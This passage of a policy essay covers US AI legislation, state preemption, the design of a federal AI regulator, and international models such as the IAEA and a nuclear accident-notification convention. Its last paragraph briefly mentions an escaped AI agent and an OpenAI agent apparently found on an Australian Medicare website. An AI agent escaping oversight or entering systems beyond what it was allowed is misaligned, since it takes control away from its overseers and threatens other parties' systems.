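The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers. It was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the previous draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so much state law.

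In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for one national law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups instead asked Congress for a strong national minimum that states can exceed (ARI, 2026). Rep. Sara Jacobs has similarly described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

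Londono's concern is reasonable where states ask for the same information in different formats. Congress could reduce this duplication without taking away the states' authority. California's SB 53 already lets state officials accept incident reports that meet an equivalent federal standard, and other states could do the same. States should keep the right to go beyond federal rules at least until a federal regulator has shown that it works.

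### What a new body would gain and lose

Any agency that regulates a single industry risks being captured by it. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, approved none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines. An AI regulator would deal mainly with a handful of companies. An agency that oversees many industries depends less on any one of them, but it usually understands each less well.

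Companies also try to influence the law that creates the regulator. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. That is one critic's reading, but legislators should be as skeptical of a careful company's draft as of anyone else's.

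Duplication is the best argument against a broad AI agency. If a hospital uses a chatbot to diagnose patients, the FDA and the medical board already oversee parts of this, and a third regulator might contradict both. But splitting up the technical work would also be wasteful. If 10 agencies each hired three people to study frontier models, none would have a team capable of examining one properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. One expert team could examine the models and share what it learned with the agencies that regulate their uses.

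Political control is a problem for both old and new agencies. President Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, so even an agency designed to be independent may not be. A new agency can be easier to shut down because fewer people depend on it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 by combining duties from seven agencies, and in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work. The president can also fire the commerce secretary, whose department promotes American business. A secretary might hesitate to halt a model that helps exports, or might threaten a halt for political reasons.

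The consumer bureau's history also shows how long a new body takes to put rules into effect. It opened a year after the law passed, and its main rule requiring mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the law. Old agencies can be slow too, as the cybersecurity agency was with its incident-reporting rule, but they already have offices, lawyers and a budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill gave its new under secretary 180 days to finish three rulemakings, with no funding or special hiring powers. An earlier draft had offered CAISI $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

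Congress could avoid much of this delay by starting with CAISI and giving it legal powers, secure funding and a Senate-confirmed director. It could pay for the work with fees on developers, just as fees cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. To limit political control, Congress should require the regulator to publish its orders and should let courts review them quickly.

An AI regulator that starts in the Commerce Department could move out later if the department's business interests interfered with its work. Congress made a similar change in 1934, when it moved enforcement of the first federal securities law, passed a year earlier, from the FTC to the new Securities and Exchange Commission. The medical boards, the FDA and the FTC should keep their authority over how people use and sell AI.

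### Problems that cross borders

An American regulator can't inspect a laboratory in China or recall a model that someone has downloaded in Brazil. It also can't assure American companies that if they slow down, their foreign rivals will too. These problems need agreements between governments, and people who propose such agreements often use nuclear institutions as an example.

The most common model for a new AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries tell the agency how much nuclear material they have, and its inspectors check the figures with measurements, seals and cameras. The inspectors look for missing amounts large enough to make a bomb, about eight kilograms for plutonium. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't force a country to comply.

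The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the program's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look beyond declared sites, but only in countries that agree to them. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

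An AI version could count advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies make, and large data centers, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. It would have more trouble with models, because inspectors can't physically measure a dangerous ability, a stolen model fits on portable drives, and developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computation.

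The politics of inspection may be harder still. The nuclear treaty puts its strictest inspection duties on countries that don't have nuclear weapons, while the first five countries to get them accept only limited inspections. But the AI laboratories that most need inspecting are in the countries that lead in AI, especially the United States and China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that international AI meetings have shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. An inspectorate with real authority over both countries is therefore unlikely soon.

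CERN, the European physics laboratory, has inspired proposals for a shared AI laboratory. Governments could pool their experts and computing power, and smaller countries would get access they couldn't afford alone. But CERN's research has little immediate commercial or military value, and CERN publishes its results. A joint laboratory for frontier AI would have to keep some of its work secret, and members would worry about which of them benefited first. It would be more practical as a center for testing methods than for building the most powerful models.

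A less famous nuclear agreement is easier to copy because it didn't require governments to open their weapons laboratories. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar agreement for AI could require a government to warn another when an escaped agent or stolen model threatens the other country's systems. Australia might then have heard about the OpenAI agent on its Medicare statistics website within days instead of months. The warning would still depend on the developer telling its own government first.
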